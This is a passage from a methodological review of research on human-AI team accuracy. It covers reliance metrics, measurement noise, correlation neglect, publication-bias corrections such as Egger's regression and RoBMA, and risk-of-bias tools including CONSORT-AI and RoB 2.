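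team accuracy = c + a × RSR + b × RAIR

Subtracting each partner's accuracy gives the team's advantage:

team − human = b × RAIR − a × (1 − RSR)

team − AI = a × RSR − b × (1 − RAIR)

If the human is better, a is larger than b, and the team has to beat the human. It does so if

a / b < RAIR / (1 − RSR)

If the AI is better, the team has to beat the AI, which requires

b / a < RSR / (1 − RAIR)

People with a RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.9 usually stick with their own answer. For them, the two limits are 0.4/0.1 = 4 and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. When the human is more accurate, there is synergy as long as the cases that only the human gets right number fewer than four times those that only the AI gets right. When the AI is more accurate, the cases that only the AI gets right must number fewer than 1.5 times those that only the human gets right.

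If one partner is right 73% of the time, the other is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 0.73 × 0.55 = 40.15% of cases. Only the more accurate partner is right in 32.85% of cases, and only the less accurate one in 14.85%.

- With a 73% human and a 55% AI, the team's accuracy is 0.4015 + 0.3285 × 0.9 + 0.1485 × 0.4 = 75.7%, which is 2.7 points above the human.
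- With a 55% human and a 73% AI, it is 0.4015 + 0.1485 × 0.9 + 0.3285 × 0.4 = 66.7%, which is 6.3 points below the AI.

People treat advice the same way in both cases, yet one team shows synergy and the other a loss. Augmentation is 2.7 points in the first case and 11.7 in the second, so the calculation also matches the result in AutoAnalysis. The teams differ because people tend to keep their own answer, which lowers accuracy a little when they are usually right and a lot when the AI is. If people had the opposite habit, with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.4, the team with the more accurate AI would show synergy and the other a loss. The pattern in the syntheses therefore does not show that better performers are better at telling good advice from bad.

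The average gain where humans were better than the AI means that those people, at least, were more likely to accept advice when it was right. If they had accepted wrong advice as often as correct advice, RAIR would have equaled 1 − RSR, and the team's accuracy could not have been higher than the better partner's.

Some evidence also supports the explanation that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, RAIR was 0.34 and RSR was 0.80. With these values, the human with 73% accuracy and the AI with 55% accuracy would reach 71.5% together, slightly less than the human alone. The AI would have to be right at least 61% of the time for the team to outperform the human. So the people who outperformed the AI in the 2024 synthesis may have used advice better than people in those datasets did, though they may also have worked with AI systems closer to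 their own accuracy.

The two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. If errors were independent, no single pair of RAIR and RSR values could produce both teams' scores. Of the pairs that give the observed 69% for reviews, the closest gives 87% for birds, where the team scored 90%. With 25 people per condition, the 3-point difference could be due to chance, or the human and the AI may have made less similar errors on the birds.

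Expertise alone doesn't seem to explain team performance. In the 2024 synthesis, average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although the two groups did different tasks. A direct test would compare relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) between people who are more accurate than the AI and people who are less accurate, on the same cases.

### How noise in the baseline creates a pattern

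The human and AI scores determine which partner counts as better, and one of them is also the baseline for the effect. A chance error in a score can therefore affect both the moderator and the outcome.

Suppose that in every experiment the true accuracy is 70% for the human, 70% for the AI and 75% for the team. Each partner's observed mean has a standard error of 2 points, as it would with 25 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. In experiments where the AI scores higher by chance, the human's score is on average 1.1 points too low, so the apparent augmentation is 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 points where the human scores higher. An analyst would find that AI helps more when it is the stronger partner, with a difference in g of about 0.23, although the true effect is the same in every experiment.

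The 2024 synthesis found a difference in augmentation of 0.34. Noise could explain much of this if the human and the AI were closely matched in most experiments and most experiments were small. Noise matters less when their true scores are far apart, because chance then rarely changes which one looks better.

If the human and AI scores are equally noisy, the better-of-two baseline makes synergy 1.1 points too low in both groups. If the AI's score is fixed, synergy is 1.6 points too low, but only in the group where the human looks better. Vaccaro and colleagues found a gain in that group, which this error would reduce, so noise is a poor explanation for the opposite signs in the two groups. Noise could help produce them only if the AI's score were noisier than the human's.

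Medical researchers faced the same problem when they asked whether treatments work better for patients at higher risk. They compared each trial's treatment effect with the share of untreated patients who had the bad outcome, which is also used to calculate the effect. Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned in the BMJ in 1996 that such analyses can lead to seriously flawed conclusions. Plotting the treated group's result against the control group's usually does not remove the bias.

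Sampling error in human scores can make AI appear to help more in experiments where people score lower, even when the true gain is constant. Suppose true human accuracy varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 4 points, AI always adds 5 points, and the standard error of the human score is 2 points. The observed human scores then have a variance of 16 + 4 = 20, of which 4 is noise. If separate groups of people provide the team and human scores, a regression of the observed gain on the observed human score has an expected slope of −4/20 = −0.2. Experiments in which people score 10 points lower therefore appear to show a gain 2 points larger. If analysts regress the team score on the human score, the expected slope is 16/20 = 0.8, although the true slope is 1.

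One remedy is to include the measurement error in the model. Guolo (2018), in *Improving likelihood-based inference in control rate regression*, describes the standard version. For human-AI teams, it would be

true team score = β₀ + β₁ × true human score + remaining differences between studies

A second part of the model describes how far each observed score may be from its true value, and how the errors in the two scores are correlated. This correlation matters when the same people work with and without the AI. In the example, the model would use the known error variance to correct the slope from 0.8 to 0.8 × 20/16 = 1, which means that the gain does not depend on people's skill.

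The correction needs a fair number of studies. In simulations with 5, 10 or 20 studies, Guolo found that the usual 95% confidence intervals for the slope contained the true value too rarely, especially when the studies were few and differed widely. Intervals based on Skovgaard's statistic, a more accurate approximation, contained it close to 95% of the time. A synthesis of synergy would also have to model the AI's score and its error.

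Sharp and colleagues prefer the simpler remedy of using patient characteristics measured at the start of each trial. In human-AI studies, the equivalents would be participants' training and the AI's accuracy on a separate test set. With raw data, analysts could also split the people who worked alone in half, use one half to decide whether the human or the AI was better, and use the other as the baseline.

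### What a yes-or-no code leaves out

Coding only whether the human or the AI was more accurate discards the size of the difference. The table shows what happens when people of different ability work with an AI that is right 73% of the time. The calculation is based on independent human and AI errors, with a RAIR of 0.4 and an RSR of 0.9 for everyone.

| Human alone | Code | Team | Compared with the human (points) | Compared with the better partner (points) |
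|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | AI better | 66.7% | +11.7 | −6.3 |
| 65% | AI better | 73.5% | +8.5 | +0.5 |
| 71% | AI better | 77.6% | +6.6 | +4.6 |
| 75% | Human better | 80.3% | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| 90% | Human better | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 95% | Human better | 93.9% | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Synergy is greatest when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, which is also where the code for the better partner changes. People with 71% and 75% accuracy therefore get different codes despite having almost the same synergy, while those with 55% and 71% share a code but have opposite results. Augmentation falls steadily as people become more skilled. A regression on the accuracy gap between human and AI would detect both patterns if it allowed for a curve that rises and falls. Vaccaro and colleagues already have much of the data for this, since they plot 315 of their effects by human and AI accuracy.

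Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether the partners make the same mistakes. For example, suppose a person is right 65% of the time and an AI is right 73% of the time. If they are never wrong on the same case, the team reaches 76.3% and beats both. If the person is right only in cases where the AI is also right, the team reaches 68.2% and does worse than the AI alone. The codes, the accuracies and people's response to advice are the same in both scenarios.

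Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why a human and an AI make different mistakes. They may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the AI has only the scan, or they may process the same information differently. An analyst can use the description of an experiment to code whether the partners had different information, even without their answers to individual cases.

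### Earlier research on reliability thresholds

Human-factors researchers studied the same question with alarms and other diagnostic aids long before the current experiments. They varied an aid's reliability (roughly, how often it is right) and measured how well people performed with it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized such studies and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%.

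*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) gives a similar threshold of about 75% and cites Wickens and Dixon. Below the threshold, people may keep using an aid they would do better to ignore. The paper also cites work from 1987 for the finding that when an aid is more reliable than the person, performance rises above what the person could achieve alone but stays below what complete dependence on the aid would give. This would now be called augmentation without synergy.

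The formula for team accuracy suggests that how accurate an AI must be to help its users depends on how accurate they are themselves. If errors are independent, and RAIR is 0.34 and RSR is 0.80 as in Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who are right 80% of the time benefit only from an AI that is right at least 70% of the time. The threshold rises to 84% for people who are right 90% of the time, while people who are right 60% of the time benefit from any AI that does better than chance. A 70% threshold is therefore a poor rule for buying software unless the users resemble those in the original studies, many of whom were doing another task at the same time.

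Experiments on signal detection also show how much accuracy people lose by rejecting a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with or without an aid that gave an answer and its certainty. The aid had a d′ of 3, equivalent to about 93% accuracy if signals appear half the time and the aid has no bias towards either answer. The teams performed almost as poorly as the least efficient methods the paper considered for combining two judgements. They also used their combined information less efficiently than pairs of people did.

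### Correlation neglect

People can also misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has seen the same test agrees. If the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the test has too much influence on the diagnosis. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of AI advice into the value of its new information and the harm from using it badly. Advice makes people less accurate when the harm exceeds the value. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, develops this into a formula for when the human, the AI or the team will be most accurate. The formula depends on each partner's ability, how much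 weight people give the AI, and overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight. If the person already knows half of the AI's evidence, the formula implies that the team is more accurate than either partner alone for any AI up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the AI is more accurate alone. If the overlap is 90%, the team is best only when the AI's accuracy is between about 68.0% and 70.7%. An AI below that range makes the person less accurate, because it mostly repeats evidence the person has already counted.

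When overlap is low, the formula reproduces the pattern in the 2024 synthesis, with synergy when the human is better and eventually a loss as the AI improves. Again, this requires no change in people's behaviour. When overlap is high, the formula predicts that a weak AI will harm performance, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found an average gain where humans were better. Correlation neglect is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it could explain why some teams did worse than the human alone.

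Kong and colleagues tested their theory on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers, each randomly assigned to one of two AI models, answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers who had answered before seeing the AI's response. On average, the workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI.

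| AI model | AI alone | Team | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.55 |

Teams did worse than GPT-4o alone but about as well as the weaker Llama model alone. Kong and colleagues found no sign that the workers treated the two models differently (p = 0.92), and estimated that the models' abilities explain about 93% of the difference in how much people gained. Random assignment makes this better evidence that the same behaviour can have different results than a comparison between unrelated studies would be. But both models were more accurate than the workers, so the experiment cannot show whether people who outperform an AI judge its advice better.

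The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal decision-maker would. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. People who reject too much good advice can therefore still catch some wrong answers that a simple rule would accept.

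ChatBench is a weak test of correlation neglect because the overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The workers gave the AI so little weight that the overlap would have to exceed 86% before a weak AI could make them less accurate. The data rule out complete neglect of the overlap, but they can't be used to estimate precisely how much people allowed for it.

*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), an MIT announcement republished by Life Science Network, describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right. The researchers suggest that the software could show its uncertainty in such cases and prompt the radiologist to look for other evidence. RAIR and RSR cannot detect this harm because they leave out cases where the human and the AI make the same mistake. To detect it, researchers would also have to measure people's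 confidence before and after the AI agrees with them, and whether they stop looking for further evidence.

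## Checking for publication bias and small-study effects

A meta-analysis averages results that researchers wrote up and, in most cases, journals accepted. If researchers and journals favor experiments in which an AI helped, the published results overstate how much it helps. This is called publication bias. It can also occur within a paper, for example when researchers measure speed and accuracy but report only the outcome that improved. Analysts can't see the missing results, so they look for suspicious patterns in the published ones.

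### Small experiments and exaggerated effects

Publication bias distorts small experiments the most. With 20 people in each of two groups, the standard error of g is about 0.32, and a difference is statistically significant only if g is about 0.64 or more. If the true effect is 0.35, every significant gain overstates it by at least 80%, and so does the average of many such gains.

The table gives the statistical power of experiments with two separate groups, meaning their chance of finding a significant effect. The effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.64 are the average synergy loss and the average augmentation in the 2024 synthesis.

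| People per group | True effect 0.23 | True effect 0.35 | True effect 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| 50 | 21% | 41% | 89% |
| 130 | 46% | 80% | over 99% |

Many studies of how people use computers are small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey by Caine of user studies at venues such as CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The median study in the survey had 20 participants, and three quarters had 46 or fewer. Cabrera and colleagues had 25 participants per condition in their experiments on reviews and birds. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), researchers calculated that an experiment with 25 participants would clearly support their main hypothesis only 41% of the time.

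Some recent studies are much larger. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) planned for 150 people per group, after a calculation showed that 130 would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35. The typical sampling variance in the 2024 synthesis, about 0.03, is what two groups of about 70 people would give, so its experiments are not all tiny.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

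A funnel plot shows each effect against its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. If all studies share one true effect and none are missing, the points form a symmetrical funnel, because small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

Egger's regression tests for this asymmetry. In its three-level form it adds the standard error to the model that analysts use for the average:

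g = b₀ + b₁ × standard error + u + w + e

If b₁ is 2, a study with a standard error of 0.3 will on average have an effect 0.4 larger than a study with a standard error of 0.1. The intercept, b₀, is the predicted effect in an infinitely large study, so analysts can use it as a corrected average. Nakagawa, Lagisz and colleagues, in *Methods for testing publication bias in ecological and evolutionary meta-analyses*, explain that this correction is too large when there is a real effect. If the slope is significant, they recommend correcting with a second regression that uses the squared standard error instead.

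A significant slope shows a small-study effect, which may not come from publication bias. Researchers who expect a large effect may plan a small experiment because they need fewer people to detect it. In AutoAnalysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, and they are cheap to recruit in large numbers, so larger studies may show smaller gains. In small laboratory experiments, each person may also judge more cases, which raises g even when the gain in accuracy is the same. Analysts can add these features to the regression if they have coded them.

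When true effects vary a great deal, a funnel plot hardly looks like a funnel. The tau-squared for synergy is 1.19, so results from experiments with a standard error of 0.1 have a standard deviation of 1.10, and results from those with a standard error of 0.3 have a standard deviation of 1.13. The points form a column, and a few missing studies would be hard to notice.

Tests for selective reporting produce too many false positives when they treat several effects from one experiment as independent, according to simulations by Rodgers and Pustejovsky (2020) in *Evaluating meta-analytic methods to detect selective reporting*. Regression with robust variance estimation kept false positives at the intended rate. But every method they evaluated had little or no power to detect bias unless it was strong, so a non-significant test is weak evidence that a literature is unbiased.

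### Why Egger's test can mislead with Hedges' g

The standard error of g depends on g itself, because the variance of g includes the term g² / (2(n₁ + n₂)). With 20 people per group and no small-sample correction, the standard error is √0.100 = 0.32 when g is 0 and √(0.100 + 0.028) = 0.36 when g is 1.5. If two experiments are the same size, the one with the larger effect therefore appears lower in the funnel plot. If most effects are positive, larger effects then tend to have larger standard errors even when no study is missing.

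This artefact is stronger when the same people work with and without the AI, because g² has more influence on the standard error in that design. With 40 people and a correlation of 0.5 between their two scores, the standard error rises from 0.16 at g = 0 to 0.23 at g = 1.5.

Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues (2017), in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, simulated meta-analyses with no publication bias. A sound test would wrongly detect bias in about 5% of them. The table shows how often Egger's test did so when each meta-analysis had 300 studies.

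| Participants per study | No true effect | True effect 0.5 | True effect 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 30 | 10% | 96% | 100% |
| 60 to 320 | 5% | 12% | 34% |

In these simulations, every study had the same true effect. True effects vary in human-AI research, which spreads out the values of g and makes the artefact stronger.

The remedy is to measure precision by sample size alone. Zwetsloot and colleagues used 1/√n, where n is the total number of participants. With small studies and a true effect of 1.0, this brought false alarms down to 4%, and the test still detected simulated publication bias 72% of the time. They also reanalysed five published meta-analyses that had reported asymmetry, and the asymmetry disappeared in three. *Testing for funnel plot asymmetry of standardized mean differences* (Pustejovsky and Rodgers, 2019) likewise found that a simple change to the standard error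 formula keeps false alarms close to the intended rate.

For two separate groups, analysts can use √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which leaves out the term that contains g. It equals 0.32 for two groups of 20, whatever the effect size. Nakagawa and colleagues put this measure into a multilevel regression, so it also works when an experiment reports several effects.

### Methods that correct the average

Trim-and-fill is the simplest correction. It removes small studies that have no counterpart on the other side of the funnel plot, recalculates the average, puts the studies back and adds a mirror image of each one. If a study has an effect of 1.2 and the new average is 0.4, its mirror image has an effect of −0.4.

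The method assumes that all studies share one true effect, and it becomes less reliable as true effects vary more. The artefact in g can also distort its results. Zwetsloot and colleagues applied the method to 785 results from animal experiments. The method added no studies when they used the original units, but after they standardised the same results, it added 196 and cut the average from 2.8 to 1.9.

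Selection models estimate how likely a result is to be reported, given its p-value. The simplest common version has three parameters: the average true effect, tau-squared, and λ (lambda). λ is the likelihood that a non-significant result gets reported, relative to a significant one, so a value of 1 means no selection (American Institutes for Research, *How to Read Step-Function Selection Model Results*, 2025).

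Suppose researchers run 100 experiments. Forty find a significant gain, with an average effect of 0.8, and the other 60 average 0.1, so the overall average is 0.38. If all 40 significant results are published but only 15 of the other 60 are (λ = 0.25), the published average is (40 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.1) / 55 = 0.61. An analyst who knew λ could count each published non-significant result four times and recover the 0.38.

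In practice the model estimates λ by comparing the published results with the distribution they would have if none were missing. It allows for heterogeneity but usually assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, and the correction can be wrong if they don't. The estimates are also less precise than an ordinary average. Versions that handle several effects per experiment are recent. Citkowicz, Pustejovsky and Joshi (2026), in *Estimating beta-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects*, tested one that replaces the sudden jump at p = 0.05 with a smooth curve. In their simulations it had negligible bias and outperformed standard methods when reporting was selective, but ordinary methods were more precise when reporting was not selective.

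Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which Berger and colleagues used to study feedback, combines several corrections. It fits models with and without a true effect, heterogeneity and publication bias. Some of the bias models assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value, while others adjust for the relationship between effects and standard errors. RoBMA then averages the estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. It also reports a Bayes factor for bias. In *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI and mathematics learning, the Bayes factor was 0.36, which would lower a 50% prior probability of bias to about 27%. The averaged effect was 0.50, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.72.

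RoBMA has a three-level version, but *LLAMA LIMA* notes that it can't yet account for correlated sampling errors, such as those from a shared control group. *A meta-analyst should make informed decisions* describes tests of RoBMA on data from replication projects that had published all their results. RoBMA still indicated publication bias, because true effects varied and researchers had chosen larger samples where they expected smaller effects. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that averaging pulls estimates towards zero. If the models that include an effect estimate it at 0.4 and have a combined probability of 50%, averaging in the models with no effect gives 0.2, even if no model that includes an effect estimates it at 0.2.

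### Results for human-AI teams

Vaccaro and colleagues ran Egger's regression with the ordinary standard error in AutoAnalysis, and their description of the 2024 tests implies that they also used it then.

| | Human-AI synergy | Human augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: Egger slope (95% confidence interval) | −0.67 (−2.39 to 1.04) | 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16) |
| 2024: p-value for the slope | 0.438 | 0.002 |
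| 2024: rank correlation of effects with sampling variances | 0.05 (p = 0.121) | 0.19 (p < 0.001) |
| AutoAnalysis: p-value for the slope | 0.098 | below 0.001 |
| AutoAnalysis: studies that trim-and-fill added | 0 | 0 |

In both syntheses, smaller experiments showed more augmentation, but there was no significant asymmetry for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI improves human performance. Their 2024 paper is inconsistent about publication bias. They report potential evidence of it for augmentation in the methods section, but state in the limitations section that they found none.

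The contrast between the two outcomes is less clear than it looks from the p-values. The interval for the synergy slope extends to 1.04, so it does not exclude a moderate small-study effect in favour of synergy. AutoAnalysis has only 171 effects for synergy and 1,955 for augmentation, so asymmetry is harder to detect for synergy.

The artefact in g could also explain part of the contrast. If each experiment has two equal groups, its size is unrelated to its true effect, and effects follow a normal distribution, the artefact alone produces a slope of roughly

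average standard error × average g × variance of g / (8 × variance of the standard errors)

If the standard errors had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (invented figures), the average squared standard error would be 0.05. Adding this to the published tau-squared gives a variance of observed effects of 0.45 for augmentation and 1.24 for synergy. The expected slopes are then 0.2 × 0.64 × 0.45 / 0.08 = 0.7 for augmentation and 0.2 × −0.23 × 1.24 / 0.08 = −0.7 for synergy. On these assumptions, the artefact accounts for about a third of the asymmetry in augmentation. For synergy, it pushes the slope down, so it could hide a preference for publishing gains. Vaccaro and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could repeat the test with a measure based on sample size.

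The 2024 meta-analysis did not correct its averages, to preserve the original data and because many methods overcorrect. These are good reasons to keep the published average, but a corrected figure beside it would have shown readers how much bias could change the result. With an average standard error of 0.2, Egger's regression would put augmentation in a very large experiment at about 0.64 − 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.25. If 0.7 of the slope is an artefact, leaving 1.26, the estimate is about 0.39. Both figures are rough, and this method tends to give estimates that are too low, but they suggest that the true average could be well below 0.64.

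In AutoAnalysis, trim-and-fill left the augmentation average at 0.53 despite the clear asymmetry in the funnel plot. Because the data vary so much, this is only weak evidence that the average is unbiased, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle the question.

The 2024 data show no sign of time-lag bias, which arises when favourable results appear sooner than unfavourable ones. This bias would make average effects fall over the years, but synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023.

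When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 synergy data with RoBMA, the Bayes factor for publication bias was 1.23, which is practically no evidence either way. Their code also sets the expected direction of effects to negative, so the one-sided bias models test for a preference for publishing losses, whereas the usual concern is a preference for gains.

### Could publication bias explain the average loss?

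Vaccaro and colleagues argue that publication bias would favour experiments in which teams gained from combining humans and AI, so it is unlikely to explain the negative average of −0.23. If journals select for synergy itself, this is right, and the true average is even lower.

But the asymmetry is in augmentation, and selection for high augmentation can also inflate synergy because both outcomes use the team's score. Suppose the team's true score is 4 points above the human's, each observed mean has a standard error of 2 points, and only significant gains (above about 5.5 points) get published. The average published gain is then 7.3 points. Half of the extra 3.3 points comes from teams scoring above their true average by chance, and half from people working alone scoring below theirs. Synergy is therefore overestimated by 1.7 points where the AI outperforms the human and has a fixed score,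 and by 3.3 points where the human outperforms the AI. This also supports the argument that the true average is lower.

Selecting for augmentation also has an opposite effect, which is to lower the average published synergy. Average augmentation was 0.74 where the AI was the better partner and 0.40 where the human was, so journals that favour augmentation would tend to publish more experiments with a superior AI. Those experiments had an average synergy of −0.54, compared with 0.46 for the others. If researchers ran equal numbers of each, the average would be −0.04. If journals then accepted experiments with a superior AI at twice the rate of the others, the published average would be (2 × −0.54 + 0.46) / 3 = −0.21, close to the reported −0.23.

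The AI alone outperformed the human alone for about two thirds of the effects in the 2024 synthesis. That may reflect the tasks and systems that researchers chose, but nobody knows what the unpublished experiments found. Publication bias could produce a negative average synergy, so finding one does not rule out bias. Egger's test could miss this kind of selection if it affected large and small experiments alike. A selection model based on the p-value for synergy could also miss it, because journals would be selecting on a different comparison.

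### Bias in research on AI and learning

Evidence of publication bias is much stronger in research on education. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe bias. The corrected average was 0.20 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.32), about a third of the uncorrected estimate, which was therefore about 0.6.

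After correction, the prediction interval runs from −1.52 to 1.91. If true effects follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.9 and roughly 40% of them are negative. Bartoš and colleagues found no type of study with consistent benefits and no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. They conclude that broad claims about learning gains from AI are premature.

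The objections to RoBMA also apply here, since the corrected average includes models with no effect and the true effects vary enormously. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) makes a related criticism of another meta-analysis, whose prediction interval ran from −1.05 to 1.77. That interval implies many large harmful effects, but none of the published studies had reported one. Replication Index takes this as evidence that the normal distribution is the wrong assumption. Another possible explanation is that harmful results go unpublished, and the published effects alone can't show which explanation is right.

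Individual meta-analyses often find no bias. For learning to program, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports an Egger p-value of 0.585, and trim-and-fill added no studies. Bias may be weaker in that literature, whose average effect is also small, but a single meta-analysis has little power to detect it. Many meta-analyses don't test for it properly. According to the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, none of the meta-analyses in an audit by Patrick O'Neill had assessed publication bias sufficiently.

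The correction for learning shows that an average of 0.6 from a large literature can shrink to 0.2 once analysts allow for selective publication. The size of that correction does not apply to team performance, which involves different outcomes and research communities.

### What to report when the methods disagree

No correction works best in all conditions. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes the resulting dilemma: to choose the right method, analysts need to know the true effects and how strong the bias is, but they can only learn these from a correct adjustment. Averaging over methods avoids the choice, although the answer still depends on which methods go into the average. A useful report would therefore do the following:

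- Name the tests and corrections in the plan, before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise analysts can pick the method that gives the answer they prefer.
- Call asymmetry a small-study effect, and list other features that differ between small and large experiments, such as the type of participant and the number of cases per person.
- Give the slope of Egger's regression with its confidence interval, the number of experiments, and the measure of precision. With Hedges' g, that measure should depend only on sample size and study design.
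- Show the uncorrected average beside every planned correction, including the ones that changed nothing, and state which assumptions the data violate.
- Say which conclusions hold under all the corrections. For augmentation in 2024, the rough estimates of 0.25 and 0.39 are both positive, so they still support the claim that AI helps people on average. They do not support calling the effect "medium to large", as the 2024 paper does.

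## Judging the quality and reporting of the studies

Corrections for publication bias account for missing results, but the published results may themselves be wrong. Researchers may have compared unequal groups, lost participants or measured the wrong outcome, and their paper may leave out the details that would show this.

Reporting guidelines list what authors must state. Risk-of-bias tools help assessors judge whether flaws in a study's design or conduct distort its result, and other tools appraise the synthesis itself. A paper can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, researchers who report that a third of their participants dropped out have followed the guideline, but their result may still be untrustworthy.

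### The current tools

Most of these tools come from medicine. CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) added 14 items for trials of AI. The extended checklist is known as CONSORT-AI. When they searched a US trial registry in 2019, only seven of its 316 AI trials had published results. They wrote the items before chatbots were widely used, and none mentions prompts.

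CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which a 30-item edition replaced in 2025. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) lists data sharing among the new topics. Anyone reporting a new AI trial therefore needs the 2025 checklist as well as the 14 CONSORT-AI items.

| Tool | What it is for | What it covers | What it leaves out for human-AI studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of randomised trials of AI in healthcare | Algorithm version, choice of input data, the AI's output and its role in decisions | The AI's score alone, outcome feedback, participants' pay |
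| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reports of early, small-scale clinical use of AI advice | Usability, learning curves, safety, how often users agree with the AI | Laboratory experiments, comparison with the AI alone |
| RoB 2 (2019) | Risk of bias in a result from a randomised trial | Assignment, departures from the plan, missing data, measurement, selective reporting | Whether the control group suits the reviewer's question |
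| ROBINS-I (version 2, 2025) | Risk of bias in a result from a non-randomised study | Confounding, selection of participants, measurement and others | Biases specific to an AI's score |
| PRISMA (2020) | Reports of systematic reviews | Search, selection, methods and results, in 27 items | Whether the methods were sound |
| AMSTAR 2 (2017) | Conduct of reviews of healthcare treatments | 16 questions, some of them critical | Choice of baseline, an AI with only one score |
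| GRADE | Certainty of all the evidence on one outcome | Bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision, publication bias | A separate rule for AI systems that have since changed |

ROBINS-I is useful for studies in which people choose for themselves whether to use an AI. If the most skilled radiologists adopt new software first, their patients would probably have had more accurate diagnoses even without it. According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias*, algorithms in the new version suggest a judgement based on the assessor's answers to set questions.

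In their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues followed PRISMA, but their methods section describes no risk-of-bias assessment. They relied on peer review for quality control and acknowledge that the studies may still vary in rigour. Under AMSTAR 2, a missing assessment is a critical flaw, and a review with one critical flaw can be rated at most "low". The rating concerns how the review was conducted, so a low rating does not mean that the average synergy of −0.23 is wrong.

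A hospital could use GRADE to rate the evidence for the average augmentation of 0.64. Evidence from randomised experiments starts at "high". It might lose one level because the effects vary so widely and another because many participants were crowdworkers doing tasks unlike the hospital's. The rating would then be "low", even before the hospital considered small-study effects or flaws in the experiments.

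### Assessing one trial

RoB 2 has five domains, and assessors apply them to one result at a time. Everett and colleagues' randomised trial of clinicians and GPT-4 provides an example. Clinicians who had the AI from the start scored 85%, while the other group scored 75% before seeing its advice. An assessor of this 10-point difference would consider the following:

- Random assignment: the groups had 27 and 43 clinicians. If each clinician had an even chance of joining either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This is only a weak warning sign. The assessor would check how the researchers assigned people and whether the groups had similar experience.
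- Departures from the plan: clinicians inevitably knew whether they had the AI. The assessor would ask whether those without it could have consulted another chatbot, and whether the researchers analysed everyone in their assigned group.
- Missing data: clinicians completed up to six cases in an hour, so slower ones may have left some unfinished.
- Measurement: the graders did not know where an answer came from, which is a strong safeguard. It would be weaker if AI-assisted answers had a recognisable style.
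- Selective reporting: each answer had several parts, such as possible diagnoses and next steps, which researchers could score separately or together. The assessor would compare the published score with the one in the registered plan.

Missing cases could bias the result even if the AI affected only speed. Suppose clinicians average 80% on the first four cases and 60% on the last two, which are harder, with or without the AI. Clinicians without the AI finish only the first four cases and average 80%. Those with it finish all six and average (4 × 80 + 2 × 60) / 6 = 73%, so the AI seems to make them less accurate. Presenting the cases in random order would remove this bias.

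The trial's other comparisons need separate assessments. The 43 clinicians improved from 75% to 82% after consulting the AI, but they always answered alone first, so a second look at the case might have raised their scores without any advice. If an experiment randomises the order in which each person works with and without the AI, assessors can use the version of RoB 2 for crossover trials. This version also considers carry-over, which occurs here if people learn something from the AI and then use it when working alone.

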